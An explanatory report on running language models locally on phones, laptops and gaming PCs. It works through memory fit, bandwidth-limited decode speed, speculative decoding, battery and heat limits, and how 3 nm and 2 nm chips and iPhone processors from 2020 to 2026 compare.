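# Chip Manufacturing, Memory Supply and AI Models That Run on Phones and Personal Computers

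## How an AI model runs on a phone or a personal computer

On-device inference, also called local inference, means running a trained AI model on the user's own phone or computer instead of on a remote server. Inference means using a model, as opposed to training it. Most people who use a chatbot still send their prompts to a data centre, but phones, laptops and gaming PCs can now run language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, without an internet connection.

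Running a model on a phone or personal computer has four practical benefits, according to *On-Device LLMs in 2026*, which the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, a trade group, condensed from an overview by Vikas Chandra and Raghuraman Krishnamoorthi. Answers can start sooner because nothing has to travel to a server, private data stays on the device, the developer has no servers to pay for, and the model works without an internet connection. Chandra and Krishnamoorthi also say that the cloud is still better for the hardest reasoning and the longest conversations.

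Running an AI model on a phone or personal computer depends on memory as well as the processor. A model normally has to fit into the device's memory before the speed of the processor matters. Each new generation of processors does more arithmetic for the same power, which can help new devices run better models, but memory is made in separate factories and has its own prices and rate of progress.

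### One request, from storage to answer

Suppose someone asks a phone with no internet connection to summarise a long email. The phone runs Qwen2.5-7B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba and often used in phone experiments.

A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training sets and that do not change during inference. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion of them, which take up roughly 15 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. The file is stored in flash, also called NAND, the large, cheap and slow memory that keeps photos and apps when the power is off. To use the model, the phone copies the weights into DRAM, its working memory, which is much faster but much smaller. Apple (2026) sells the iPhone 18 Pro with between 256 GB and 2 TB of flash. The phone has 12 GB of DRAM, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max* (2026), which took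 the figure from Apple's developer software because Apple does not advertise it. A 15 GB model would fit easily in the phone's flash but is too large for its DRAM.

The usual solution is quantization, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. Four bits allow only sixteen levels, so the software rounds every weight to the nearest one and keeps a scaling factor for each small block of weights. By simple multiplication, the 15 GB file shrinks to a little under 4 GB. Real files are somewhat larger, because rounding loses information and practical formats use some of the saved space to limit that loss. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026) tested two such formats on a Samsung phone, one of which keeps the most sensitive parts of the model at 6 bits.

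Loading a model and preparing a processor to run it both take time. For a small model that handles images and text, *Phase Matters* (2026) reports a start-up delay of 536 milliseconds on one of a phone's processors and 84 milliseconds on another. An app can avoid the delay by keeping the model loaded, but the model then occupies memory that other apps might need.

Software on the phone first splits the email's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. Each model family splits text differently. Across the eight models that Ehsani's group ran, the same prompt came to between 93 and 119 tokens, so "tokens per second" is a slightly inconsistent unit for comparing models.

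What follows has two phases. In the first, prefill, the phone processes the whole prompt at once. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time: the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The total wait is roughly

time for prefill + (number of tokens in the answer × time per token).

During prefill, the processor fetches a block of weights from DRAM once and applies it to every token of the prompt, so each fetch supports a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it has to fetch the weights again for each new token and uses them only for that token's arithmetic. In *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore describe prefill as limited mainly by computing power and decode as limited mainly by memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes per second that can move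 between DRAM and the processor.

In their measurements on a OnePlus 15, a high-end Android phone, the set-up that read prompts fastest with Qwen2.5-7B read about 1,400 tokens per second and wrote about 17. At those rates, reading a 1,000-token email takes less than a second, and writing a 200-token summary takes about twelve seconds. *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate a phone's apps, reports nearly the same ratio for a smaller model, with prefill (reading) about 82 times faster than decode (writing). Both ratios come from the processor that gives prefill the greatest advantage. On an ordinary CPU the gap is much narrower, mostly because reading is slower there.

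While the model runs, the phone also fills a second store in DRAM, the KV cache (for "key" and "value"). The cache holds intermediate results for every token so far, which the model needs to produce the next one. Without it, the phone would have to reprocess the entire text at each step. The cache grows with every token read or written. This hardly matters for a short email, but in a long conversation or with a long document the cache can become larger than the weights, as Chandra and Krishnamoorthi point out, so a model that loads without trouble may still run out of memory an hour later. This problem does not appear in short tests such as those by Ehsani's group, which capped prompt and answer together at 512 tokens.

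### Three processors and one memory

A modern phone chip contains three processors that can run a model, and they share the same DRAM. The central processing unit (CPU) handles many kinds of work, including irregular tasks, and starts quickly, but it does little arithmetic in parallel. The graphics processing unit (GPU) applies the same operation to many numbers at once, which suits games and neural networks. The neural processing unit (NPU) is used almost exclusively for the dense matrix multiplication that neural networks rely on.

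Makers usually advertise an NPU's speed in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. Cai and colleagues put recent phone CPUs at about 0.5 TOPS, GPUs at about 4 and NPUs at over 15. These figures are not directly comparable, because the NPU figure counts operations on 8-bit numbers and the others count operations on longer ones. A bigger problem is that TOPS measures arithmetic speed, while decode spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. On four of the five models in the same study, the CPU was usually the fastest at generating text, despite having the lowest TOPS figure. NPUs also depend on the chip company's own software and work best on large blocks of fixed size, whereas a conversation grows one token at a time.

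Model designers have tried to reduce the computation needed for each token by using a mixture of experts. Such a network contains many sub-networks ("experts"), and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. OLMoE-1B-7B, one of the models on Ehsani's Samsung, has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only about one billion for any given token. Ehsani and colleagues found that it used about as much energy as a model with one to two billion parameters. The design does not reduce the memory the model needs, however, because the next token may need any of the experts, so all of them normally have to stay in DRAM.

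### Phones, laptops and graphics cards

"Consumer device" is a loose term. It covers at least three classes of hardware, and conclusions about one often fail for another.

Phones that can run a useful language model mostly have 8 to 16 GB of DRAM. According to *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, 12 GB is becoming the norm for high-end phones in 2026 and 8 GB for mid-range ones, while entry-level phones mostly have around 4 GB. TrendForce expects an average of 8.5 GB across all phones. A model has to share this memory with the operating system and every open app, and the Edge AI and Vision Alliance says that often less than 4 GB is left over. That may well be about right for an average phone, but it seems too low for the best ones, because Ehsani's Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, with background activity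 held down, ran a model of 9 billion parameters, whose weights need at least 4.5 GB even at 4 bits.

Research on phones tends to use expensive models. All four phones in the study by Cai's group had 16 GB of memory. Ehsani's group chose a flagship phone partly because the AI models would not run reliably on cheaper ones. In *I Ran Local LLMs on My Android Phone*, a writer for the technology site It's FOSS reports that a phone with a high-end chip from a few years ago generated a usable 8 to 10 tokens per second, while a mid-range Galaxy A54 with 6 GB of memory struggled even to load a two-billion-parameter model.

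In laptops with unified memory, the CPU and GPU share one large pool of DRAM, so the GPU can work on a model too large to fit on an ordinary laptop graphics chip. Apple (2026), announcing new MacBook Pro laptops in March, offered up to 128 GB with its top chip, the M5 Max. HP's ZBook Ultra, which uses an AMD chip, also offers up to 128 GB, and its GPU can use up to 96 GB of that, according to AEC Magazine. These maximum configurations are expensive, and an ordinary laptop has a fraction of that memory. Small desktop computers can have more, up to 192 GB with AMD's newest chips of this kind. TechRadar's *Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 mini PCs with 192GB RAM emerge* covers several of these machines.

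A gaming PC has a separate graphics card with its own memory soldered on. Desktop cards have up to 32 GB, the amount on Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090. That is much less than the best-equipped laptops offer, but it is considerably faster, so a model that fits in it responds quickly. A model that does not fit must also use the computer's main memory, which makes it run much more slowly. Graphics chips in thin laptops have much less memory, between 4 and 8 GB in the 14-inch workstations that AEC Magazine used for comparison.

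A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 GB for its weights at 4 bits each. It can run on a large gaming card, so it is true that it runs on consumer hardware, but no iPhone on sale can hold it. It is just as easy to misapply findings from phones to desktop PCs. A finding that a model drains the battery or overheats the case is very useful to a phone maker but has little relevance for someone with a desktop.

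### Built-in models and downloaded models

There are two ways for a model to get onto a device, and they differ most in who controls it afterwards.

A device's maker can build an AI model into the operating system, as Apple does with Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on recent iPhones. The model is closed. Apple selects and updates it and decides what apps may do with it, and users cannot replace it with another. Apple also decides who gets which features. Siri AI, the new version of its assistant, was not available on iPhones in the European Union at launch and is not available to users under 13. Some features also use Apple's servers, which it calls Private Cloud Compute, so a feature's presence on a phone is weak evidence that the phone can run it alone. Apple sets daily limits on some of the features that need these servers.

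The user can also download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can obtain and run. This takes no special skill. It's FOSS describes the process on Android: the user downloads a file from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and loads it into an app. The model then works without an account or an internet connection, and a user with some expertise can retrain it to behave differently. Unlike a company that runs a cloud service, the model's developer cannot see the prompts, refuse a request or withdraw the model, so running a model this way affects oversight as well as convenience.

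### Who makes the parts

Four kinds of company help make each device. A chip designer such as Apple, Qualcomm or AMD designs the processor. A foundry, most often TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures it on a particular process node, a generation of chip manufacturing with a name such as "5 nm", "3 nm" or "2 nm". The name doesn't give the size of any part of the chip. Memory makers, among them Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea, produce the DRAM in different factories using different methods. The device maker buys or designs the processor, buys the memory and decides how much of it each model of phone or laptop will get. Some companies have more than one of these roles. Apple designs chips and sells phones, and Samsung makes both memory and phones. Because processors and memory come from separate industries, one can improve while the other doesn't. With the iPhone 18 Pro, Apple moved to a 2 nm chip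 and advertised double the AI processing power of the previous one, but the phone has the same 12 GB of memory as its predecessor. It costs $100 more, in a year when memory is scarce, as MacRumors notes.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Arithmetic is enough to determine whether a given model fits on a device and the maximum speed at which it could run. Foundry data and chip specifications provide only manufacturers' claims about how much a new process node or processor improves on the last. The speed, heat and battery drain that a user will actually get must be measured on real devices. Developers' reports explain how engineers fitted a model into little memory and what they gave up to do it.

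Benchmark trends measure quality and can show the lag, meaning the time between a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) reaching a score and a locally runnable or open-weight model reaching the same score. Comparisons of local and cloud inference are closer to a user's own choice because they measure which tasks the smaller model does well enough and how much money and energy it uses. Production, price and shipment records show how many people are getting devices with enough memory. Roadmaps and forecasts show what companies plan and analysts expect, but they do not establish what will happen. An analysis of controls can establish who can still restrict a model once it is on someone's own device, and incidents and misuse studies can show what people have already done with such models.

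## What arithmetic says about memory, speed and battery life

The calculations need only published figures for the model's size and the device's memory, bandwidth, arithmetic speed and battery capacity. The results are upper limits, which a device can exceed only if the model or the way it runs changes.

### Fitting the model into memory

The memory that a model needs while it runs is

weights + KV cache + overhead.

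Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, used this sum to estimate the largest model that one gaming card can run. It allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter for a model at 4 bits, slightly more than half a byte because of the extra data in practical formats. It added 6.6 GiB for the KV cache, at a context of about 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB for the card's own software and for memory lost to fragmentation. (A GiB, or gibibyte, is about 7% more than a gigabyte.)

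Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, which Epoch AI converts to 22.4 GiB. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 13.6 GiB for its weights, and the cache and overhead bring the total to 22.2 GiB, so it just fits. By the same method, the newer RTX 5090, with 32 GB, can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters.

Both results depend heavily on the allowance for the cache. For every token in the text, each layer of the model stores two sets of numbers, the keys and the values, so

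KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number.

Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each. Heads are parallel parts of a layer that relate each token to the ones before it. For each token, every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, each token adds 131,072 bytes to the cache, and a context of 8,192 tokens takes about 1.07 GB. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a review of the field, gives 537 MB for the same model with 4,096 tokens, which matches this calculation.

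The size of the cache depends more on the model's design than on its number of parameters. Llama 2 7B is slightly smaller but needs four times as much cache, because each of its 32 heads has its own keys and values. Most newer models share keys and values among groups of heads. Epoch AI's figure of 6.6 GiB is closer to what a large model with the older design would need. By Patel and Singh's figures, even the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 would need only about 1.3 GB for 8,192 tokens at one byte per number, the precision that Epoch AI assumes. With a cache that small, a 24 GB card has room for about 38 billion parameters instead of 27 billion.

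Long answers, however, leave less room for parameters. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens of output, and Epoch AI estimates that this requires a 15 GiB cache. The 24 GB card would then have room for only about 11 billion parameters. So 27 billion is a sensible middle estimate rather than a fixed property of the card.

On a phone, the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4.3 GB for its weights and 1.1 GB for a full cache, plus some overhead. A phone with 12 GB of memory can hold that if the operating system and other apps leave about half of it free. A phone with 8 GB would have less than 3 GB left for everything else.

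A mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters is too large for either, even at 4 bits. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Any-Rate*, a paper on a flexible form of quantization, work with a popular model of this kind, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. It takes up 61.1 GB at 16 bits, including 58 GB for the experts. When Lee and colleagues cut the experts to 2 bits and left the rest unchanged, the model kept about 95% of its average benchmark accuracy. By simple division, that version needs a little over 10 GB. It would technically fit into 12 GB of DRAM, but would leave less than 2 GB for the cache, the operating system and every other app.

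### The ceiling on writing speed

Because the processor fetches the weights again for every token it writes, the number of tokens per second cannot exceed

memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

A high-end phone with LPDDR5X, the low-power DRAM now common in such phones, can move 76.8 GB per second over 64 data lines, each carrying 9.6 gigabits per second. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits has 4.3 GB of weights, so the phone can generate at most about 18 tokens per second. Patel and Singh get 19 because they count exactly half a byte per weight. According to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, phones in general move between 50 and 90 GB per second, which limits this model to about 12 to 21 tokens per second.

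The table repeats the calculation for other models and for a 24 GB gaming card. Patel and Singh put the bandwidth of ordinary graphics memory at nearly 1,000 GB per second, and the table uses 1,000. The calculations use 0.54 bytes per parameter at 4 bits and half of that at 2 bits.

| Model | Weights in memory | Read per token | Ceiling on the phone (tokens per second) | Ceiling on the gaming card (tokens per second) |
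|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 2 bits | 0.8 GB | 0.8 GB | 95 | 1,230 |
| 8 billion, 4 bits | 4.3 GB | 4.3 GB | 18 | 230 |
| 27 billion, 4 bits | 14.6 GB | 14.6 GB | does not fit in 12 GB | 69 |
| 30 billion, 3 billion active, 4 bits | 16.2 GB | 1.6 GB | 47, but does not fit in 12 GB | 620 |

The mixture-of-experts model in the last row reads only the 3 billion parameters that a given token uses, so the phone's bandwidth would allow it to generate text more than twice as fast as the 8-billion-parameter model. But the phone doesn't have enough memory for the other 27 billion parameters. Some developers keep the idle experts in flash storage instead. The same model fits on the gaming card, where it can be faster than a dense model a quarter of its size, because a dense model uses all its weights for every token.

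The phone's maximum speed also falls as a conversation grows, because the processor rereads the KV cache for every token. With Llama 3 8B and a full context of 8,192 tokens, the processor reads 5.4 GB per token instead of 4.3 GB, which lowers the maximum from 18 tokens per second to 14.

Quantizing a model from 16 bits to 4, on the other hand, quarters its size in bytes and so quadruples the ceiling on speed. Patel and Singh compare this with Nvidia's data-centre chips, which took two generations, from the A100 to the B200, to gain about as much in bandwidth.

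### Reading speed and idle arithmetic

To read a prompt, the processor does roughly two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, according to the derivation in *RooflineBench* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026). An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs 16 billion operations per token. At that rate, a phone chip with 40 TOPS could read up to 2,500 tokens per second, or a 1,000-token email in 0.4 seconds. Cai's group measured 1,400 tokens per second with a slightly smaller model, which is the same order of magnitude.

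Long documents take longer than this formula predicts because the model also relates each token of the prompt to all the earlier ones, and that work grows with the square of the prompt's length. It is negligible for a short email, but Patel and Singh note that it dominates when prompts reach tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Doubling a chip's TOPS would roughly halve the time it needs to read a prompt, but it would do almost nothing for writing, which is limited by how fast memory delivers the weights. In decode, each weight takes up half a byte and supports two operations, so the chip does 4 operations per byte fetched, as *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) also calculates. The phone chip can do 40 trillion operations in the time its memory delivers 76.8 billion bytes, or about 520 operations per byte, so decode leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle. The arithmetic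 for one token takes 0.4 milliseconds, while fetching the weights takes 56 milliseconds.

The exact percentage of arithmetic left idle depends on the advertised TOPS, which are a best case. Bi and colleagues examined five devices, from a Raspberry Pi 5 (a cheap single-board computer) to an RTX 3090 gaming card, and found ratios of arithmetic to bandwidth between 9 and 38 operations per byte. At those ratios, decode at 4 bits would leave between 55% and 90% of the arithmetic idle. That is well below 99%, but memory still limits writing speed on all five devices.

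Data centres have the same problem. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of decode on server chips, estimates that decode uses 1% or less of the chips' main arithmetic capacity when they handle few requests at a time. A busy server can partly remedy this by processing many users' requests together, so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. *MNN-AECS* (2025), a paper on saving energy in phone inference, points out that a phone normally has one user making one request at a time. The phone therefore has no other requests to process alongside it.

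The tokens in a prompt, however, can be processed together as a batch. Each token adds 4 operations per byte, so in theory about 130 tokens are enough to keep the 40-TOPS chip fully occupied. When the prompt is shorter, the speed of reading it is still limited mainly by memory.

Arithmetic speed has been growing faster than memory bandwidth for a long time. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's graphics chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 (for 64-bit numbers), while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Those figures are for server chips, not phones. But if a new process node gives a phone chip more TOPS and the memory stays the same, the answer should begin sooner and then appear at about the same speed as before.

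### Speculative decoding

The limit on writing speed applies when the processor fetches all the weights once for every token. Speculative decoding gets around this by using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

A small draft model first writes a few tokens, say four, one at a time. The main model then processes all four together, as if they were part of a prompt, and works out what it would have written at each position. The software keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first one the main model rejects, replaces that one with the main model's own choice and discards the rest. If the main model accepts all four, the same pass supplies a fifth. Xin, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference in the Shadows* that this is faster because one trip to memory serves several tokens. With the standard rule for accepting tokens, the output is statistically the same as if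 the main model had worked alone, so a poor draft model reduces speed without affecting quality.

How much speed it adds depends on how predictable the text is. If the main model accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, and the draft model proposes *k* tokens per round, then a round produces on average

(1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*) tokens.

If we simplify by treating every token as equally easy to guess, a round with four drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80% produces about 3.4 tokens. If the draft model has half a billion parameters at 4 bits, the phone fetches 1.1 GB to draft the four tokens, then fetches the main model's 4.3 GB once to check them. That is 5.4 GB per round, which raises the maximum speed of the 8-billion-parameter model from 18 tokens per second to about 48. With an acceptance rate of only 50%, the maximum rises to about 28. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance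 reports speed-ups of two to three times, which fits the 80% case.

The draft model needs a little memory of its own. A mixture-of-experts model also gains less from drafting, because each drafted token may need different experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer for one token, so checking four tokens may require up to 32.

### Battery life

A small phone's battery stores about 15 watt-hours, or 54,000 joules. If the phone draws 5 watts while running a model, the battery lasts three hours. At 20 tokens per second, roughly the maximum for a model with 7 billion parameters at 4 bits each, the phone generates about 216,000 tokens in that time, using a quarter of a joule per token.

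The battery is sufficient for occasional use, since a 200-token summary takes less than 0.1% of it. But a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens to answer one question would use about 9% of the battery, and the user would wait almost 17 minutes. An AI agent that works in the background all day would have the same problems.

Moving data uses much of the energy. A DRAM cell stores a bit as a tiny electric charge. To read it, the memory chip has to activate a whole row of cells, amplify their charges and send the signal along wires to another chip. These wires are thousands of times longer than the ones inside an arithmetic unit, and longer wires take more energy to switch.

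Estimates of the energy needed to fetch a bit from memory differ by about a factor of two. Lee and colleagues use 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) uses 7, and Ma and Patterson's rough figures for a low-power memory module, 51 GB per second at 3 watts, also imply about 7. At 7 picojoules per bit, fetching a 4-bit weight takes 28 picojoules. The multiplication and addition that use the weight take about 0.1 picojoules according to *LLM Inference in a Flash!*, or nearly 1 including the small on-chip buffers that supply the numbers.

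Lee and colleagues combine these factors to estimate that an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits uses 144 millijoules per token, a little over half the quarter-joule above. They estimate that computation accounts for at most 0.2% of the energy.

That share is almost certainly too low for a real phone. It assumes the efficiency of a research chip working at its best, whereas a phone's NPU spends most of decode waiting for data with its circuits switched on. *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured power on a phone, a laptop and a development board. It found that the NPU and memory together took most of the extra power, and that the NPU was the main source of heat while memory contributed little. The two findings are compatible if the multiplications use little energy but keeping a large processor running at full clock speed uses a lot. A newer process node could then save battery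 during decode by reducing the energy used while waiting, even though it does not speed up text generation.

### Heat

The battery example is flawed because a phone cannot comfortably give off 5 watts of heat for three hours. Phones cool passively, without fans, and lower their clock speeds to limit the temperature of the case, as *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) describes.

By a rough calculation, a large phone can shed a little over 4 watts of heat before its back becomes uncomfortably warm. Still air and radiation together carry away about 10 watts per square metre for each degree by which a surface is warmer than the room. The front and back of a large phone add up to about 0.025 square metres. Zou and colleagues take 42°C as the highest comfortable temperature for the back of a phone, which is 17 degrees above a room at 25°C. The product of these three numbers is an optimistic estimate,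 because it assumes that the whole surface is equally warm, which it never is, and that the phone is not in a case or lying on a sofa. The limit also includes heat from the screen and the radio. At the highest clock speeds, Zou's group saw the case pass 42°C within 100 seconds.

Heat is mainly a problem for long answers and for requests that follow one another without a break. Generating a short answer for twelve seconds at 5 watts releases 60 joules, which warms a 200-gram phone by less than one degree on average.

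The energy needed to move data also limits how much bandwidth a phone can usefully have. When decode keeps the memory fully busy at 76.8 GB per second, moving the data alone takes about 2.3 watts at 3.7 picojoules per bit and 4.3 watts at 7. This power doesn't depend on the model's size, although a smaller model generates more tokens per second with it. Doubling the bandwidth would double the power unless each bit took less energy to move, and the memory alone could then produce more heat than the phone can shed. Faster memory therefore helps a phone only to the extent that it also uses less energy per bit. A desktop gaming card has fans and mains power, so it can use bandwidth that a phone could not.

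A phone can save energy by generating text more slowly. Zou and colleagues cite a study in which people read 4.8 tokens per second on average, so a phone that generates 20 per second is running at about four times that speed. Lower clock speeds allow a lower voltage, and power falls with the square of the voltage, so the phone can save proportionally more energy than it loses in speed. This does not help with the working a reasoning model produces before its answer, because users aren't waiting to read it word by word.

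### Software and other apps

Real devices fall below the ceilings for two further reasons. The first is that some of the work takes the same time even when the weights are smaller. Lee and colleagues timed an 8-billion-parameter model on a gaming card with 16 GB of memory. The layers that hold most of the weights took 5.4 milliseconds per token at 4 bits and 3.1 at 2 bits, while everything else took about 4 milliseconds in both cases. By the simple formula, halving the bits should halve the time per token, but here it cut the time by only about a quarter. The fixed part matters most for small models on fast hardware, so the ceilings of 620 and 1,230 tokens per second in the table are the least realistic.

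A model labeled "4-bit" also moves more data than the label suggests. The 144 millijoules that Lee's group calculated correspond to about 4.9 GB per token, not 4.3, because the figure includes a short KV cache and an output layer that stays at 16 bits. On the phone, the extra data alone would lower the speed ceiling from 18 tokens per second to 16.

Other apps on the phone also compete with the model for bandwidth and for space in DRAM. Xin and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model in the background on a OnePlus 13 while using 25 popular apps, one at a time. The model wrote less than 2% more slowly than it did alone, but the apps on the screen stuttered about two and a half times as often. The phone's hardware gives the NPU, which runs the model, priority access to memory, a rule intended for jobs such as recording video.

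## What foundry data and chip specifications say about 3 and 2-nanometre chips

How fast a local model runs and how much battery it uses depend on the chip, and most public figures about chips come from the companies that sell them. Foundries publish how much each process node improves on the last, and chip designers publish what a particular processor can do. The two sets of figures often differ because the designer also decides how to use the transistors.

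### What a new node changes

A transistor is a switch. Current flows through a strip of silicon called the channel, and a part called the gate turns the current on and off. A phone chip has billions of these switches. MediaTek's Dimensity 9500, a 3 nm chip from 2025, has 30 billion, according to TechInsights' *Dimensity 9500 Debuts Arm C1 Cores and Dual-NPU* (2025).

A new node fits more transistors into each square millimetre, and each one uses less energy when it switches. Most of that energy goes into charging the gate and the wires attached to it, so

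energy per switch ∝ capacitance × voltage².

Smaller parts have less capacitance, which means they need less charge to reach a given voltage. Lowering the voltage saves even more energy, because switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage. But the gate must still be able to shut off the current, and at very small sizes some current leaks through anyway.

TSMC's 2 nm node reduces this leakage with a new transistor shape. At 3 nm, the channel is an upright fin, and the gate covers three of its sides. At 2 nm, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet, a design called "gate-all-around". The gate then controls the current better, so the transistor can work at a lower voltage. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024) attributes most of the node's gains to this change and to a method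 that lets designers adjust their circuits more finely.

Each node comes in several versions. N3E is a widely used version of TSMC's 3 nm node, N2 is the basic 2 nm version, and N2P is a slightly faster 2 nm version. The table shows the gains TSMC advertises for N3E and N2P, and its targets for N2 as reported by Tom's Hardware.

| Comparison | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Logic transistors per area |
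|---|---|---|---|
| N3E (3 nm) against N5 (5 nm) | about 20% higher | over 30% lower | about 1.6 times |
| N2 (2 nm) against N3E | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | up to 1.2 times |
| N2P (2 nm) against N3E | 18% higher | 36% lower | 1.2 times |

The speed and power columns show alternatives, and no chip gets both gains in full. A transistor switches faster at a higher voltage, so a designer can take the improvement as extra speed, lower the voltage to save power while matching the old chip's speed, or take some of each. Gaining the last few per cent of speed can greatly increase the power a chip wastes. *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* (Shilov, 2023) describes a high-speed 3 nm version, N3X, that runs 5% faster than the version before it but leaks 250% more power. That may suit a server, but a phone can shed only about 4 watts of heat, so it usually benefits more from saving power.

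An NPU designer can instead keep the old clock speed and add arithmetic units. From N5 to N2P, logic transistor density rises about 1.9-fold, and each transistor uses about 55% less power at the same speed. An NPU with nearly twice as many units would therefore fit in the same area and use slightly less power. These gains took two full generations, or about six years.

Real chips gain less density than the table suggests. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that the 56% improvement for one version of 3 nm came from a single small processor core, and expects about 30% for most designs. The gain is smaller mainly because a chip also contains memory and analogue circuits, which shrink less than logic.

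### On-chip memory has barely shrunk

Processors keep data they are about to reuse in static memory, or SRAM, which sits on the same chip and is much faster than DRAM. Each SRAM cell stores one bit and normally uses six transistors. According to Shilov, a cell took up 0.021 square micrometres at 5 nm and 0.0199 in the first version of 3 nm, a reduction of only 5%. In N3E, a later version of 3 nm, the cell went back to its 5 nm size.

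TSMC's model of a typical chip is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits. If only the logic shrinks, by a factor of 1.6, the chip still has 81% of its original area (0.5 ÷ 1.6 + 0.5). Density then rises by only 23%, close to SemiAnalysis's figure of 30%.

SRAM scales better at 2 nm. TSMC lists N2P's density gain as 1.2 times for logic and 1.15 times for a whole chip, which implies that, if the mix of parts is the same, the parts other than logic shrank by about 9%. The densest SRAM on N2 holds about 38 megabits (4.75 megabytes) per square millimetre, according to TSMC's *Logic*, a page of research abstracts. At that density, the 4.3 GB of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would need about 900 square millimetres. Apple's A20 Pro, the 2 nm chip in the iPhone 18 Pro, is 98.8 square millimetres, according to a reviewer's measurement reported in Wallstreetcn's *内存价格在燃烧，芯片战争又打起来了*.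 Even if the whole chip were SRAM, it would hold only about a ninth of the weights.

The real caches are far smaller. According to a pre-launch leak described in MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Chip Leak Indicates Major GPU and Memory Bandwidth Improvements* (2026), the A20 Pro has 16 MB of cache for its fast CPU cores, the same as the A19 Pro, and 8 MB for its efficient ones, up from 6 MB. Wccftech's *A20 And A20 Pro* reports that the A19 Pro also had a 32 MB cache shared by the whole chip. If the shared cache has stayed the same size, the three add up to 56 MB, or 1.3% of the model's weights. Decode uses every weight once per token, so keeping 1.3% of them on the chip would avoid only 1.3% of the reads from DRAM.

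On-chip memory is more useful for the intermediate results that pass from one layer of the model to the next, because they are small and the processor needs them again immediately. The NPU in Qualcomm's new phone chip has 50% more shared memory, which Qualcomm says in *Why agentic AI needs a completely different mobile architecture* keeps more of the model's working data on the chip. That should reduce delays, but the weights still have to come from DRAM.

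### iPhone chips from 2020 to 2026

Apple's chips for its Pro phones have moved from 5 nm to 2 nm in six years.

| Year and chip | Node | Neural Engine (TOPS) | DRAM in the Pro phone | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, A14 | 5 nm | 11 | 6 GB | 34.1 GB/s |
| 2023, A17 Pro | 3 nm | 35 | 8 GB | 51.2 GB/s |
| 2024, A18 Pro | 3 nm | 35 | 8 GB | 60.0 GB/s |
| 2025, A19 Pro | 3 nm | about 35 | 12 GB | 76.8 GB/s |
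| 2026, A20 Pro | 2 nm | about 70 | 12 GB | 115.2 GB/s |
| Growth, 2020 to 2026 | | 6.4 times | 2 times | 3.4 times |

Some of these figures are estimates. The table assumes Apple's NPU, the Neural Engine, was no faster in the A19 Pro than in the A18 Pro, and doubles the figure for the A20 Pro because Apple advertises double the AI processing power. The bandwidth figures up to 2024 are the number of data lines multiplied by the memory's rated speed. They agree with the 17% increase for the A18 Pro in PhoneArena's *Apple introduces two faster, more efficient processors for the iPhone 16 series*. The last bandwidth figure is the A19 Pro's 76.8 GB per second plus the 50% increase Apple claims.

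On paper, arithmetic grew almost twice as much as bandwidth, but part of that growth probably comes from a change in how Apple counts operations. The A17 Pro's 35 TOPS was about double its predecessor's figure, yet Apple's M3 laptop chip, which came out a few weeks later with the same number of Neural Engine cores, had only 18. Most likely, the A17 Pro's figure counts operations on 8-bit numbers and the M3's counts operations on 16-bit numbers, which take more computation. If 16-bit operations were counted throughout, the Neural Engine's figure would have grown about 3.2 times since 2020, slightly less than bandwidth.

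That correction goes too far for the chip as a whole, because Apple has also added AI circuits outside the Neural Engine. The A20 Pro has them in its CPU and GPU, and those in the GPU do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as the previous ones, according to TechSpot's *Apple says new A20 Pro chip can sustain twice the performance* (2026). So arithmetic speed has probably grown more than memory bandwidth, but the difference is smaller than the advertised TOPS suggest. The amount of DRAM has grown less than either.

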